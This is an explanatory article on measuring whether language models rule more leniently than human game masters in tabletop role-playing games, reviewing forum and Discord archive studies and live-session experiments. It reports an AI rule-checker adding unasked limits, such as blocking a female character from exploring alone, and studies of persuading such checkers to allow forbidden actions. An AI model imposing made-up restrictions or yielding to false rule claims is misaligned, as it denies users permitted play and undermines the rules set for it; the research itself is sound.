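# Comparing human game masters and language models on identical player choices

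## What a game master decides and what a matched comparison measures

In a tabletop role-playing game, a small group makes up a story in conversation. Each player speaks for one character, while the game master describes the world, speaks for everyone else in it and decides what happens when a character tries something. The game master is called the Dungeon Master in Dungeons & Dragons, the 1974 game that founded the genre, and the Keeper in the horror game Call of Cthulhu. The role descends from the referees of wargames, though refereeing is now only part of it. *The Functions of the Gamemaster* (Wilbraham, 2024), which draws on more than 1,200 hours of running games, identifies the game master's three jobs as entertainer, storyteller and referee. These jobs can conflict when the dice come up badly, because a strict referee lets the character die and an entertainer might not want to.

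Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also run these games, and some people who play with them complain that they go too easy on the player. Softening here means giving milder consequences than a stated comparison group gives in the same situations. A researcher can test whether a model softens relative to people by running a matched comparison, in which human game masters and models receive the same scene, player action and dice result. Raters who do not know who wrote each reply then judge how severe its consequences are for the character. No published study appears to combine all of these parts, although several experiments include some of them.

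### A turn and its dice

Under the official rules in D&D Beyond's *Playing the Game*, play runs in a loop. The game master describes a scene, the players say what their characters do, and the game master narrates the result, which usually leads to a new choice. Some actions need no dice, such as walking across an empty room and opening an unlocked door. When the game master judges that an action could succeed or fail, the player rolls a twenty-sided die, adds a bonus for the character's relevant talents and compares the total with a target number. The game master sets that target, typically between 5 for a very easy task and 30 for a nearly impossible one.

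In an invented example, a thief in heavy armour reaches the edge of a gorge with guards close behind, and the player decides to jump. The game master asks for a roll and sets the target at 15, the figure for a task of medium difficulty. The player rolls a 6 and adds 3 for the thief's athletic training, so the jump fails with a total of 9. The game master still has to decide what the failure means, because the roll doesn't settle it. One reply might have the thief fall, break a leg and lose the pack, while another might have the thief catch the ledge and climb up unhurt.

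### Where leniency can enter

The thief's fall is only one of four places where a game master can be lenient. The earliest is the decision whether to ask for a roll. DM David's *How to Turn D&D's Swingy d20 Checks Into a Feature That Can Improve Your Game* quotes the Dungeon Master's Guide, which lets a game master declare any action automatically successful at any time. DM David recommends using this power generously for easy tasks, so that a mighty barbarian does not fail to open a pickle jar. But a game master who lets a character in heavy armour leap over a gorge without a roll has removed the danger.

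If the game master calls for a roll, the difficulty they set greatly affects the thief's chance of success. With a bonus of 3 and a target of 15, the thief needs at least a 12 on the die, which happens 45 per cent of the time. Lowering the target to 10 raises the chance to 70 per cent. The game master could also treat the armour as a Disadvantage, which under the rules means rolling twice and keeping the lower die. At a target of 15, that reduces the chance to about 20 per cent. Players would find any of these rulings normal. If the game master had called the jump very easy, with a target of 5, the thief would have made it across with the same total of 9.

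The game master then decides the size of the consequence, which some games set in their rules. In Daggerheart, a fantasy game, a roll succeeds or fails and is also either "with Hope" or "with Fear". According to the rules reference *Running an Adventure*, a failure with Hope calls for a minor consequence, such as an attack by an adversary. A failure with Fear calls for a major one, such as separation from the party or the permanent loss of an important opportunity. Dungeons & Dragons leaves more to judgement. D&D Beyond's *The Basics* advises Dungeon Masters to imagine consequences in a way that makes the game fun for everyone, but it doesn't specify how large they should be.

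Finally, a later turn can undo the harm, as when a travelling healer mends the leg in the next reply or the pack washes up downstream. Some recovery is part of the game. Dungeons & Dragons has ways to counteract even a character's death, as D&D Beyond notes in the same advice. A researcher has to separate this kind of recovery from rescues the game master invents.

The wording of the test determines which of these forms of leniency a study can detect. If every game master is told that the jump failed, they can differ only in how severe they make the consequence. If they are told only that the die showed a 6, and must decide whether the jump needed a roll and against what target, the study can also detect leniency in those decisions. It can detect the undoing of harm only by including a later scene that opens with the leg already broken.

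### Why people suspect the models

Much of the suspicion comes from players. Latitude runs AI Dungeon, a text-adventure service in which a language model narrates the results of whatever the player types. In the notes to *Wayfarer-12B*, a model it released for download, the company reports hearing "over and over" that modern models are "too nice" and never let players fail or die. It blames alignment training, in which developers use human feedback to steer a model's behaviour, for turning most models away from darkness, violence and conflict.

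Latitude built Wayfarer as a remedy. It had one language model narrate AI Dungeon scenarios while another played as one of five player types. Neither model could see the other's reasoning, and each run continued until it reached a length limit or the main character died. These adventures made up half of the data for the second stage of training. Latitude aimed for a pessimistic tone, in which failure is frequent and no "plot armor" keeps the hero alive. The company says players liked the result more than it had expected.

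The complaints Latitude describes are decent evidence that some customers of one service wanted more danger, but weak evidence about human game masters. Latitude doesn't say how many players complained, and a player who finds a model too nice may be comparing it with a strict human game master, a video game or nothing in particular. The company's current catalogue, AI Dungeon's *AI Models and their Differences*, also makes it hard to generalize about how harsh language models are. It lists Wayfarer Small 2 and Harbinger for players who want harsh consequences, and Hearthfire for those who would rather spend an hour in a fictional coffee shop. Instructions matter too. Latitude advises players who want less conflict from Wayfarer Small 2 to delete any mention of a "dungeon master" from the prompt. Any softening that a comparison measures therefore applies only to the model and instructions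 tested.

A second line of evidence concerns villains, whom the game master also plays. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called Moral RolePlay, with 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each model received a character profile and a scene and continued the story in character. Language models then rated the portrayals, giving a penalty from 1 to 5 for each inconsistency with the character's listed traits. The score is 5 minus half the total penalty, minus a tenth of the largest single penalty, plus a small bonus for each turn of dialogue.

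Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop is between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the models already do worse with characters who are selfish but not evil. Like Latitude, Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training is the cause. They note that some models with strong safety training rank low on villains despite ranking high for general conversation.

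These scores measure how faithfully a model portrays a character, which is different from how soft it is on players. In one of the paper's examples, Claude Opus 4.1 had to write a scheming queen and a paranoid king, and produced a shouting match with insults and physical threats. A game master with that weakness would play villains poorly but might still have the thief fall into the gorge. The scenes come from literary fiction, and Yi and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to games. The published scores also don't include any human performers.

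So neither source shows what a person would have done with the failed jump. That person might not have been severe, since human game masters soften outcomes too. The official advice in D&D Beyond's guide is that a game master who rolls dice behind a screen may ignore a critical hit (an automatic hit from rolling a 20) to save a character's life, but should not do so too often and should never let the players know. Wilbraham, relying on the sociologist Gary Alan Fine's early study of role-players, describes such changes as very common and usually in the players' favour. A model that lets the thief catch the ledge may be doing what many human game masters would do.

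### The quantity to measure

The unit of a matched comparison is the decision point: a fixed scene, player action and dice result to which every game master in the study must respond. Raters give each reply a severity score, which records how much the consequence costs the player's character, on a fixed scale where a higher number means a heavier cost. For decision point *i*, let *H*ᵢ be the mean severity of the human replies and *M*ᵢ the mean severity of the model's replies. With *n* decision points, the average difference is

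*D* = (1/*n*) × Σ (*H*ᵢ − *M*ᵢ)

A positive *D* means the model was more lenient than these human game masters, and a negative *D* means it was harsher. Each decision point counts once, however many replies the researchers collected for it. Everyone sees the same dice, so nobody can secretly change a roll to be lenient, and any leniency has to appear in the ruling.

A model might spare characters from death but punish small mistakes heavily, and the two habits could cancel out to an average difference *D* near zero, so the differences at each decision point are worth keeping too. The spread among human game masters also matters. Suppose that four of them answer the gorge scene with severities of 4, 4, 3 and 1. Their mean is 3, so a model that averages 2 is softer than the mean but harsher than one of the four. The human baseline is the full spread of human severity at the decision points.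 It describes what people do, so a model that departs from it has not necessarily ruled badly.

Comparing the average scores of many human-run games and many model-run games would be unreliable because the two sets would contain different situations. The invented figures below use two such situations, the leap over the gorge and a clumsy lie to a guard.

| | Leap over the gorge | Lie to a guard |
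|---|---|---|
| Mean human severity | 3 | 1 |
| Mean model severity | 2 | 0 |
| Share of situations in human-run games | 20% | 80% |
| Share of situations in model-run games | 80% | 20% |

The model is one point milder in both situations, so *D* is 1. But the average is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 over the human-run games and 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 over the model-run games. The model looks harsher in the raw comparison only because its players met more gorges.

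Real games differ in style and rules as well as in their mix of scenes. According to advice from D&D Beyond, "No two DMs run the game in exactly the same way", and one group may want gritty realism where another wants superheroes. Wilbraham contrasts the rules of Dungeon World, where a group must apply a rule whenever a described action matches its trigger, with those of the fourth edition of Warhammer Fantasy Roleplay, whose "Golden Rule" lets a group change or ignore any rule that spoils the fun. If a human ran the first game and a model ran the second, their severity would differ for reasons unrelated to which one was human.

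Two games that begin with the same scene soon stop being comparable, because each ruling changes what comes next. If one game master rules that a thief falls and another that the thief catches a ledge, the first thief enters the next scene with a broken leg and no pack, in mortal danger from guards the second can outrun. By the third or fourth turn, the two game masters are ruling on different situations, and a gentle reply to the injured thief cannot be compared with a gentle reply to the healthy one. A frozen history gives every game master the same earlier text at every decision point, so they all respond to a thief in the same condition.

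## Comparing models with the game master's actual next turn in recorded games

When a group plays in writing, a researcher can cut the record just before one of the game master's turns, give a language model the text up to that point as a frozen history, and compare its reply with what the game master wrote next. Researchers have done this in two experiments with Dungeons & Dragons. Neither measured severity, but their archives contain many human rulings that a severity study could use.

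### Forum games, 2022

In a play-by-post game, the group plays on a web forum and each person writes a post when their turn comes. Callison-Burch, Tomar and colleagues (2022), in *Dungeons and Dragons as a Dialog Challenge for Artificial Intelligence*, collected 896 of these games from D&D Beyond's forum, with the company's permission. The average game has eight players and about 65,000 words, and the games contain 815,106 turns and 532,270 dice rolls in total. The researchers then gave LaMDA, a Google language model trained on conversations, the seven most recent turns and had it write the next one.

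The study compared five versions of LaMDA, four of which were trained on the forum games. Three of those four also received labels with facts such as a character's class or whether the group was in combat.

Six professional raters, all fantasy fans, scored the models' replies and the actual next post. Five had played role-playing games and three had run them. The raters first read the same seven turns as the model, along with a list of the players and their characters. They judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the situation, and they rated how interesting it was on a 10-point scale. A reply counted as specific if it followed logically from the story so far, regardless of how detailed it was.

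| Author of the reply | Makes sense | Specific | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA without forum training | 81% | 85% | 3.57 |
| LaMDA with forum training | 90% | 90% | 3.91 |
| The same, with labels for earlier turns | 86% | 88% | 3.96 |
| The same, with labels for the current turn | 88% | 90% | 3.96 |
| The same, with labels for all turns | 87% | 88% | 3.92 |
| Person in the game | 92% | 92% | 4.17 |

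People scored slightly higher than the models on all three measures. Human posts written in character scored 1.02 points higher for interest than human posts about rules or strategy, a much larger difference than the 0.21 points between people and the best models. A model could therefore narrow that gap just by staying in character more often.

The human scores cover players and game masters together, because the human reply was whatever post came next, and Callison-Burch and colleagues don't report the two separately. In their sample rating page, a barbarian called Del searches a room for his lost axe. The Dungeon Master asks for an investigation check, and the player reports a 3. The Dungeon Master then describes Del overturning tables and tearing open crates, with his anger getting in the way of the search. That post is a human ruling on a poor roll, but it appears only as background to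 the four replies on the page, which are all written for Del.

### Discord games with recorded dice, 2023

*FIREBALL* (Zhu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) recorded games on Discord, a messaging service where some groups use a program called Avrae to roll dice and track fights. The archive covers nearly 25,000 fights and 8 million messages. Avrae records each character's health, the dice and the result of each action exactly, whereas Callison-Burch and colleagues had used software to guess the state of the game from the text of the posts.

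The researchers treated messages posted just after an action as narration of its result. They kept only messages from the Dungeon Master or the person who entered the command for the action, often a player. They trained four versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on 20,000 examples. One version received only the last five messages and another only the command. A third received the messages and the result of the action, and the fourth also received details of everyone in the fight.

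The 45 evaluators were Avrae users, and 37 of them had run games with it. Each rated three to seven scenarios from a set of 75, and every scenario had at least three evaluators. For each scenario, they read the last fifteen messages and the condition of everyone in the fight. They then answered the same three questions as the forum raters about one reply from each model and the message a person had actually sent.

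| Author of the reply | Makes sense | Specific | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with recent messages | 36% | 27% | 4.27 |
| GPT-3 with the command only | 41% | 37% | 4.72 |
| GPT-3 with messages and result | 52% | 48% | 4.98 |
| GPT-3 with messages, result and full details | 55% | 47% | 4.60 |
| Person in the game | 54% | 48% | 4.91 |

The two models that knew the result of the action did about as well as people, with no significant difference on any measure. The human scores were surprisingly low, though. Only 54 per cent of human messages made sense, against 92 per cent in the forum study. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people were referring to earlier events that the evaluators couldn't see.

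Confusion about who was speaking is probably another reason. The sample rating page describes every reply as the Dungeon Master's narration, but the human reply on that page came from a player. The player's character, Umbrage, plays magical pipes to frighten seven monstrous dogs, and three fail to resist. The player's next message moves Umbrage back into the fight without mentioning the pipes' effect. An evaluator who expected a Dungeon Master to narrate the result had good reason to mark it down. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many of the 75 human messages came from Dungeon Masters, so we can't get a score for game masters from this study either.

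The evaluators' comments were more relevant to consequences than their scores were. Some disliked replies that decided what a player's character said or did. Others noticed that models described wounded monsters as dead, including a mind flayer that had survived a critical hit. Zhu and colleagues attribute this error to the training data, in which people tend to narrate big moments such as kills but not routine damage. This tendency would also distort a severity baseline drawn from the same archive, since the consequences people narrated may be more dramatic than the ones they skipped.

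### Why a human reply is needed

Both experiments gave raters the same context for every reply, included a human reply and left the authors' names off the sample pages. Tests without a human reply are much harder to interpret. *Skill Check* (Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2023) used fixed tests on three chatbots of the time, ChatGPT, Bard and OpenAssistant. In one type of test, the game master describes a scene that makes an action impossible, and the player tries it anyway. For example, a character facing a burning door can barely move their arms and so can't use anything in their backpack, but the player says the character takes out a bucket of water and puts out the fire. To pass, the model had to stop the action and explain the contradiction. In this example, the model let the character pour the water and clear a small opening in the flames.

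The chatbots passed only 4 of 30 tests of this type across English and Spanish. Góngora and colleagues noticed that the models kept adjusting the story to fit whatever the player tried. The models may have been lenient, or they may have lost track of the character's arms. No human game masters took the tests, so we can't tell whether people would have been stricter. A person might also miss the detail, or enjoy the idea enough to allow it.

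The more recent *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model runs the game and another checks whether each player action is allowed. All nine experienced players who tried it had at least one action rejected, but six answered "yes" or "rather yes" when asked whether the checks were easy to bypass. This study also has no human rulings on the same actions, so we can't tell whether a human game master would have been harder to get around.

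### What the archive experiments leave out

The most important omission is severity. The thief's broken leg and the lucky catch at the ledge can both make sense, fit the story and hold a reader's interest. A model could match human game masters on all three scores while giving players much milder consequences.

The models also differ from the ones players complain about. Eight of the nine versions were trained on posts by human players, so they had probably picked up some human habits about consequences. Latitude's complaint concerned modern models and their alignment training. Rating the severity of the old replies would therefore provide little evidence about a current chatbot, and a new study would have to collect new replies.

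Each scene also has only one human reply. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *I Cast Detect Thoughts*, reused the forum archive to train models that guide players towards a goal. They found no significant link between how closely a model's wording matched the human reply and whether raters found the model's reply fluent. They suspect this is partly because many different replies can suit the same scene. Having one human reply also makes severity hard to compare. An archive would contain only one of the four human replies to the gorge scene, which scored 4, 4, 3 and 1, so a model reply that scored 2 would look two points too soft beside a 4 and one point too harsh beside the 1.

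Over many scenes, these accidents tend to cancel out. The four scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4. If that spread were typical, and 200 scenes came from 200 different game masters, using one human reply per scene would add an uncertainty of about 1.4/√200, or 0.1 points, to the average difference *D*. An archive could therefore be enough to detect general softening. To tell whether a model fell outside the human range at a particular scene, several new game masters would have to answer that scene.

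### Turning an archive into a severity test

Later studies have used these archives for other purposes. In *Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?*, Delafuente, Honraopatil and Martin (2025) had two small models choose the current player's next command in 4,071 game states from FIREBALL. They checked whether the command had the right format and named real weapons, spells and targets, but they didn't study narration. *Collaborative Storytelling and LLM* (2025) compares the language of whole model-generated sessions with transcripts of the live-streamed show Critical Role, so its human and model game masters weren't responding to the same scenes. A review of earlier research in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) lists turning ordinary language into commands and game states into narration as the tasks that the large Dungeons & Dragons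 datasets support, so rating the severity of consequences would be a new use.

A researcher would start by finding risky actions that failed. This is easier in FIREBALL, which records whether an attack hit, whether a character resisted a spell and how much damage followed. But the archive covers only fights, in which the rules and Avrae usually determine the consequences before anyone narrates them. If an attack deals 9 points of damage, a game master can add a dropped sword or a broken shield but has less freedom than with the thief at the gorge.

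The forum archive has more open situations, such as Del's search, but its labels don't include whether an action succeeded. Scenes could instead be selected by the dice alone, for example every check with a total of 7 or less, with a success given a severity of zero. This would be safer than keeping only the scenes where the Dungeon Master's next post describes a failure, which would discard every case in which a Dungeon Master let a poor roll succeed. Those are some of the most lenient human rulings, and excluding them would make people look harsher than they are and models softer by comparison.

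The next step is to keep only scenes in which the Dungeon Master wrote the ruling. Callison-Burch and colleagues assumed that whoever wrote the first post of a game was its Dungeon Master. A researcher could check this assumption by hand for a few hundred scenes, but finding those scenes among 815,106 turns would take some automation. Zhou and colleagues automated a similar search for posts in which the Dungeon Master steers the players. They trained a model on about 2,500 human labels and used it to label the rest of their data. The model picked out the key sentence about 70 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for random guessing, so people would still need to check the final selection.

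The researcher then cuts each record just before the ruling and withholds the human reply. In Del's case, the models would see the search, the request for a check and the result of 3. One model might let Del find the axe under the last crate, while another might have the noise attract more orcs. Blind raters would score the severity of these replies and of the Dungeon Master's real one. The raters would need to know that every reply is a game master's ruling, which would be true this time.

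The 5,743 stories published in *STORIUM* (Akoury, Wang and colleagues, 2020) are a less suitable source because players may write outcomes that a game master would decide in Dungeons & Dragons. The stories come from a collaborative writing site where a narrator sets challenges on cards and the players tackle them in their own entries.

### Hazards of old games

Models may already have seen the game master's actual next turns in training. Zhu and colleagues released FIREBALL as a free download under a licence that allows reuse, and the forum games were on the web before anyone collected them. *Reinforcement Learning Environment with LLM-Controlled Adversary in D&D 5th Edition Combat* (2025) assumes that models have trained on online rules and records of play. The compiler of *Roleplay Forums 2023-04*, a large collection of forum posts, discusses how to prepare the posts for training and believes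 that much of the material is missing from the usual public web collections. Exposure may therefore differ between models.

A model that has memorized the game master's reply will tend to repeat its consequence, which pushes the measured difference towards zero and hides any softening by the model. A researcher can test for this by giving the model the first half of the reply and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. A model that doesn't can still have learned from the game, so unpublished games are safer.

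The human game master also knew things that the record leaves out. A Dungeon Master may go easy on Del because his player lost a character the week before, or because the axe matters to a later scene. When Zhou and colleagues had people predict which ability check a player in the forum games would make next, the predictions were right only about 76 per cent of the time, which gives some idea of how much a reader misses. Missing information may not explain every error, since players can act unpredictably, but Zhou and colleagues think that long-term goals and personal style played a part.

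Current models can reduce this problem because they can read an entire 65,000-word game, whereas LaMDA received seven turns. The game text still leaves out private notes and conversations away from the forum. Raters also can't read 65,000 words for every scene, so they might take a reference to an old event for an error. Using scenes from early in a game would help because there is less history to miss.

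Finally, games that end up in public archives aren't typical. The FIREBALL groups played by text on Discord servers whose administrators had agreed to the recording. Critical Role is even less typical, because one fixed group plays it for an audience. Rameshkumar and Bailey (2020), in *Storytelling with Dialogue*, turned 159 episodes of the show into a dataset of 398,682 turns. A game master with an audience might spare a character whom viewers have followed for dozens of episodes, or might kill the character because the death would make a better show.

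## Live sessions run by a human or by a language model

An archive lets a researcher examine one ruling at a time, while a live session also shows the player whether an injury lasts, a villain's threats come true and a bad decision can end the game. Researchers began running such sessions soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT as a Dungeon Master* (Triyason, 2023) draws on recordings of games that ChatGPT ran and comments from new players and experienced Dungeon Masters. It concludes that ChatGPT could give beginners a quick introduction to Dungeons & Dragons. A year later, a thesis at Utrecht University compared a model with human Dungeon Masters running the same adventure.

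### The Sunless Citadel for one player

Sakellaridis (2024), in *Exploring the Potential of LLM-based Agents as Dungeon Masters*, trained ChatGPT further on the Critical Role transcripts. The agent also had the text of The Sunless Citadel, a published adventure for beginners. The hero hears of a magical fruit and climbs down into a buried fortress. Goblins there have taken a dragon from the kobolds, small reptilian creatures, and a druid called Belak tends a corrupted tree in the gardens below.

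Each participant played alone with the agent in a simple text program, at a time of their choosing. Sakellaridis looked mainly for experienced Dungeon Masters as participants, who would know what makes a session work. The agent invented a character for each player. The thesis discusses seven players' games. As a control, three participants played the same adventure one-to-one with a human Dungeon Master, also using characters the model had designed. Sakellaridis doesn't say how many people ran those three games, whether they were typed or spoken, or whether the three players had also tried the agent.

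The players then filled in the core part of the Game Experience Questionnaire, which has 33 statements such as "I felt skilful", each rated on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". According to its manual, *Game Experience Questionnaire English*, the answers give scores on seven components. Some averages in the thesis are above 4, so Sakellaridis probably scored the answers from 1 to 5.

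| Component | Human | Agent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.4 | 4.06 | 0.0043 |
| Positive feelings | 4.2 | 4.03 | 0.0085 |
| Flow | 4 | 3.76 | 0.0259 |
| Immersion | 3.35 | 4.13 | 0.0465 |
| Negative feelings | low | low | 0.0545 |
| Challenge | 1.6 | 1.73 | 0.3754 |
| Tension or annoyance | 1 | 1.27 | 0.7074 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if human and agent sessions had the same average. Sakellaridis treats values below 0.05 as significant. By that threshold, human sessions had the advantage in competence, positive feelings and flow, and agent sessions had it in immersion. But with seven tests, one can easily fall below 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.007, and only the difference in competence remains significant.

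Even that result should be treated cautiously, because the p-values look too small for so few players. The groups' average scores for positive feelings differ by only 0.17 points. With seven players and three controls, that gap gives a p-value of 0.0085 only if the standard deviation within each group is about 0.07. The component averages five statements, so changing one answer by one step moves a player's score by 0.2. A standard deviation of 0.07 would therefore require nearly everyone in a group to have the same score. Sakellaridis doesn't publish the standard deviations, so readers can't check whether this happened.

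### Did the agent go easier on its players?

The players' comments are better evidence of softening than the scores are. Three of the seven players said their characters seemed to be in too little danger, and three felt forced down a particular path. Sakellaridis suggests that the agent took a conservative approach to conflict, perhaps to avoid overwhelming players.

However, the thesis asks what impressed and disappointed players only about their sessions with the agent, so there are no comparable comments about the human sessions. The three players in the human-run sessions may also have felt too safe. Even if Sakellaridis had asked them and none had complained, the evidence would have been weak, because three complaints spread at random among ten players would all fall in the group of seven 29 per cent of the time. If about 43 per cent of players with the agent and 10 per cent of players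 with a human felt too safe, a study would need about 30 players in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

The agent's instructions could also explain the mild play. They set the tone as "Whimsical & Heroic", which is reasonable for a beginners' adventure but doesn't encourage injuries like broken legs. They also include a six-step outline that ends with guiding the player to a final confrontation with Belak. The outline may have contributed to both complaints, because a game master who must get the hero to the last scene has a reason to keep the hero alive and to push the player back onto the path.

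The agent also had instructions that discouraged softening: to be impartial, follow the rules, include death in the story and end the game early only if the character died. If it followed the tone instruction and neglected these, that choice would itself be a kind of softening. To test the effect of the tone instruction, Sakellaridis could have run the same agent with a grim tone or none at all, or given the human Dungeon Masters the same written instructions. The thesis doesn't report either test.

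One printed exchange shows how hard it is to judge leniency without a human ruling on the same action. A player asks Yusdrayl, the kobolds' leader, to send a force against the goblins as a distraction while the hero frees the dragon. She praises the plan, agrees to it and warns of swift and merciless revenge if she is betrayed. The agent's instructions call for a roll when a player tries to persuade another character, but the exchange doesn't include one. Skipping the roll may be lenient, but a human Dungeon Master could also reasonably decide that Yusdrayl needs no persuading, since she wants her dragon back.

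The human sessions can't settle such cases, because the stories diverged. Only four of the seven agent players dealt with Yusdrayl, five met a timid kobold called Meepo, and one ran out of time before reaching Belak. The players also knew whether they were playing with a person or a program, which can change how they judge the same text. For example, a Dungeon Master trying an AI for the first time may look for faults that they would forgive in a friend.

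Sakellaridis included one task with matched material. Each participant described a room containing a partly destroyed cage, a crying kobold, an altar with ritual objects and some crates, and the agent described the same room. A week later, the participants saw the descriptions in pairs, one from a human and one from the agent, and chose the one they preferred. Sakellaridis doesn't report which descriptions they preferred. If the prompt had been a failed roll instead of a room, this would have been close to the matched comparison needed to study severity.

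### Danger and player questionnaires

Challenge is the closest of the seven components to danger, but its scores didn't reflect what the three players described. The agent's games scored slightly higher than the human-run games, and both scores were near the bottom of the scale. The challenge statements cover whether the game was hard, whether the player felt challenged, pressured or short of time, and how much effort it took. A riddle can take a lot of effort without putting anyone at risk, and a player can attempt something potentially fatal, such as the thief's leap over the gorge, in one sentence.

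The tension component is even easier to misread because, in this questionnaire, tension means feeling annoyed, irritable or frustrated. The human score of 1 means that the three controls weren't irritated, but it doesn't measure suspense. A player whose thief is hanging from a ledge might be thrilled and still report no tension.

The questionnaire also may not measure seven separate things. *GEQ*, a reference page on the instrument, summarizes a 2018 validation study by Johnson, Gardner and Perry, which found some support for treating flow, immersion, competence and positive feelings as separate components. It found none for challenge, tension and negative feelings, which seemed to overlap with other components. The component a researcher would most want to use here is therefore one of the least reliable.

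Without a record of what happened to the characters, we can't tell from the competence scores whether the agent softened the game. The agent's players felt slightly less capable than the controls. This could be evidence against softening, since players who succeeded at everything should have felt more capable. But success that comes too easily may not feel like skill, in which case a lenient game master would lower the competence score.

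Sakellaridis had transcripts of the agent's games, saved by the program, and used them to study consistency and how well the agent adapted. The same transcripts could have shown how often the agent asked for a roll, how many rolls failed, how much health each character lost and whether anyone came close to dying. Recordings of the three control games would have allowed the same counts for the human game masters. These counts would measure consequences directly, although they would still depend on both the game master's severity and the situations players happened to enter.

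Later studies have used other questionnaires or larger samples, with much the same limitation. *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026) had 33 players question suspects in two versions of a game, one run by a language model alone and one with added story structure. It reports no significant difference on any of its nine survey items after Bonferroni correction, but the two versions may still have treated players differently. *Orchestrated Reality* (2026) describes a plan to replace the Game Experience Questionnaire with an 11-item alternative, partly because researchers have validated the newer questionnaire's structure. Better validation makes a score more trustworthy as a measure of experience, but the score still wouldn't show how harsh the game was, because players can enjoy both harsh and gentle games.

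### Later sessions without a human game master

Most of the later experiments compare one AI system with another or test a single system, so they can't show whether a model is softer than people. Some help explain why players might find a model soft.

CriticaLLM uses one model as game master and another to check the players' actions. In its test, six of the nine experienced players answered "no" or "rather no" when asked whether their choices had an impact. Five gave one of those answers when asked whether the system understood their intentions, and seven did when asked whether there were interesting surprises or twists. The survey had no question about danger.

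Berlaimont and colleagues attribute the weak impact to how little of the story the model receives. To keep prompts short, the system supplies only a plot summary and the last three phases of play. It stores some events on the map, so a smashed door can stay smashed, and it tracks health as a number. But an injury that exists only in the narration can drop out of the prompt after three phases. A thief with a broken leg might then run from the guards because the injury is no longer in the prompt. To the player, this looks just like the travelling healer who appears from nowhere, though the game master did not decide to be kind.

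The system can also be too strict. The checking model blocked a player from shooting an arrow at a ghost because ghosts have no physical body. It also stopped a female character from exploring alone, although it allowed a male character to do the same. If rulings are averaged, harsh ones like these could cancel out lenient ones.

Berlaimont and colleagues tested permissiveness more systematically by trying to talk the checking model into allowing forbidden actions. They used eleven kinds of persuasion, including begging, flattery, false claims about the rules and urgent pleas that the character would otherwise die. Each model received ten prompts of each kind, 20 times each, for 2,200 trials per model. The models usually refused, but Llama 3.3 gave in much more often than Gemma 2. Giving human game masters the same prompts would show whether they give in to the same kinds of persuasion.

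The experiment also used old models (Llama 3.3, Gemma 2, Mistral Small and GPT-4o mini) and prices from May 2025. Newer models can process far more of a game at once, so the forgotten broken leg may be less of a problem for them. Two of the researchers had already described a similar system in a master's thesis, *Large language models as RPG game masters* (Vanwichelen and Berlaimont, 2025), which also examined how easily players could influence the models.

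In *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences*, a second group (Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues, 2025) built two versions of a solo game called ChatRPG and had twelve players try both. The static version sends the model a fixed set of instructions along with the history of the game. The agentic version divides the work between two programs built on the model. A narrator reasons about each action and can use software tools to resolve it, while an archivist records changes to the world. The researchers varied which version came first because the order of play could affect the comparison.

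Many players described the static version as overly permissive. One said the agentic version's characters were "not just going to accept anything". The agentic version scored higher on all fourteen measures, and the researchers counted nine of those differences as significant. On a scale from −3 to 3, players' sense of mastery was 0.68 with the static version and 2.33 with the agentic one. This fits the idea that people feel more skilled when a game master resists them, although the agentic version also had clearer goals and easier controls.

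The static version was still harsh in some ways. Players complained that characters stumbled or hurt themselves for no good reason when the system couldn't identify a target. One player tried to kick a ball and tripped instead. A blind rater would score that fall as more severe than a clean kick, but it has little to do with a fair penalty for a risky choice. Severity scores alone therefore can't show whether a game master was strict or misunderstood the player's action.

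The instructions again make it hard to tell what caused the permissiveness. Both versions include the instruction to "describe everything that happens as the player completes this action", which, read literally, means the thief's leap has already succeeded. The wording can't be the whole explanation, since the agentic version used it too and still seemed less permissive. The agentic version's narrator could also use a tool to inflict injuries of low, medium, high or extraordinary severity, but the tool's description limits it to harm that a character can't dodge, reduce or avoid.

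Each time that tool's narrator injures a character, it has to choose a severity level, and a researcher could save the choice along with the player's action. Jørgensen and colleagues don't report how often the narrator chose each level, but they do report that OpenAI's content filters interrupted some fights. When a filter blocks a violent reply, the player sees less harm than the model would have narrated, so a study should record blocked replies separately from mild ones.

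Two of the same researchers, Jørgensen and Tharmabalan, then built a third version that follows a published adventure. In *Narrative Adherence in LLM-driven Games* (2025), twelve players completed the adventure and then returned to three scenes involving a puzzle, an enemy and an ally. In each scene, the player attempted something that would derail the story, and the game offered four different responses: refusing outright, giving the player more information, having another character object, or showing the consequences of the action. Only the response changed within each scene, which avoids the problem of diverging stories.

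The players rated how appropriate each response was, from −3 to 3. Consequences averaged 2.19, objections from another character 1.94, more information 1.67 and outright refusal −2.03. Players chose consequences as their favourite in 18 of 36 cases and never chose refusal. Five experienced game masters had ranked the same methods and two others before the test. Unlike the players, they favoured the gentler method of giving more information, which had an average rank of 1.2, while consequences and objections tied at 2.4.

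The "consequences" that players liked were often only a preview. Several players described a vision of what would happen if they went ahead, after which the game still prevented the action. One liked being able to "do the funny stuff" in the vision. The thief would see the fall and the broken leg, then be back at the edge of the gorge, unhurt. This reply might score zero on a severity scale. Players' liking for these previews doesn't show that they want their characters to suffer lasting consequences.

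TechRadar's *As a human D&D Dungeon Master, AI will never replace me* (2026) gives an anecdotal account of playing with two newer models. Every roll succeeded with Gemini 3.6 Flash, and there was little or no combat with ChatGPT 5.5.

### When a human edits the model's draft

A live session allows a direct comparison between human and model if the model drafts each reply and a human game master revises it before the players see it. The draft and the revision then respond to the same scene, action and dice result. Each comparison covers a single turn, so the players can take the story wherever they like.

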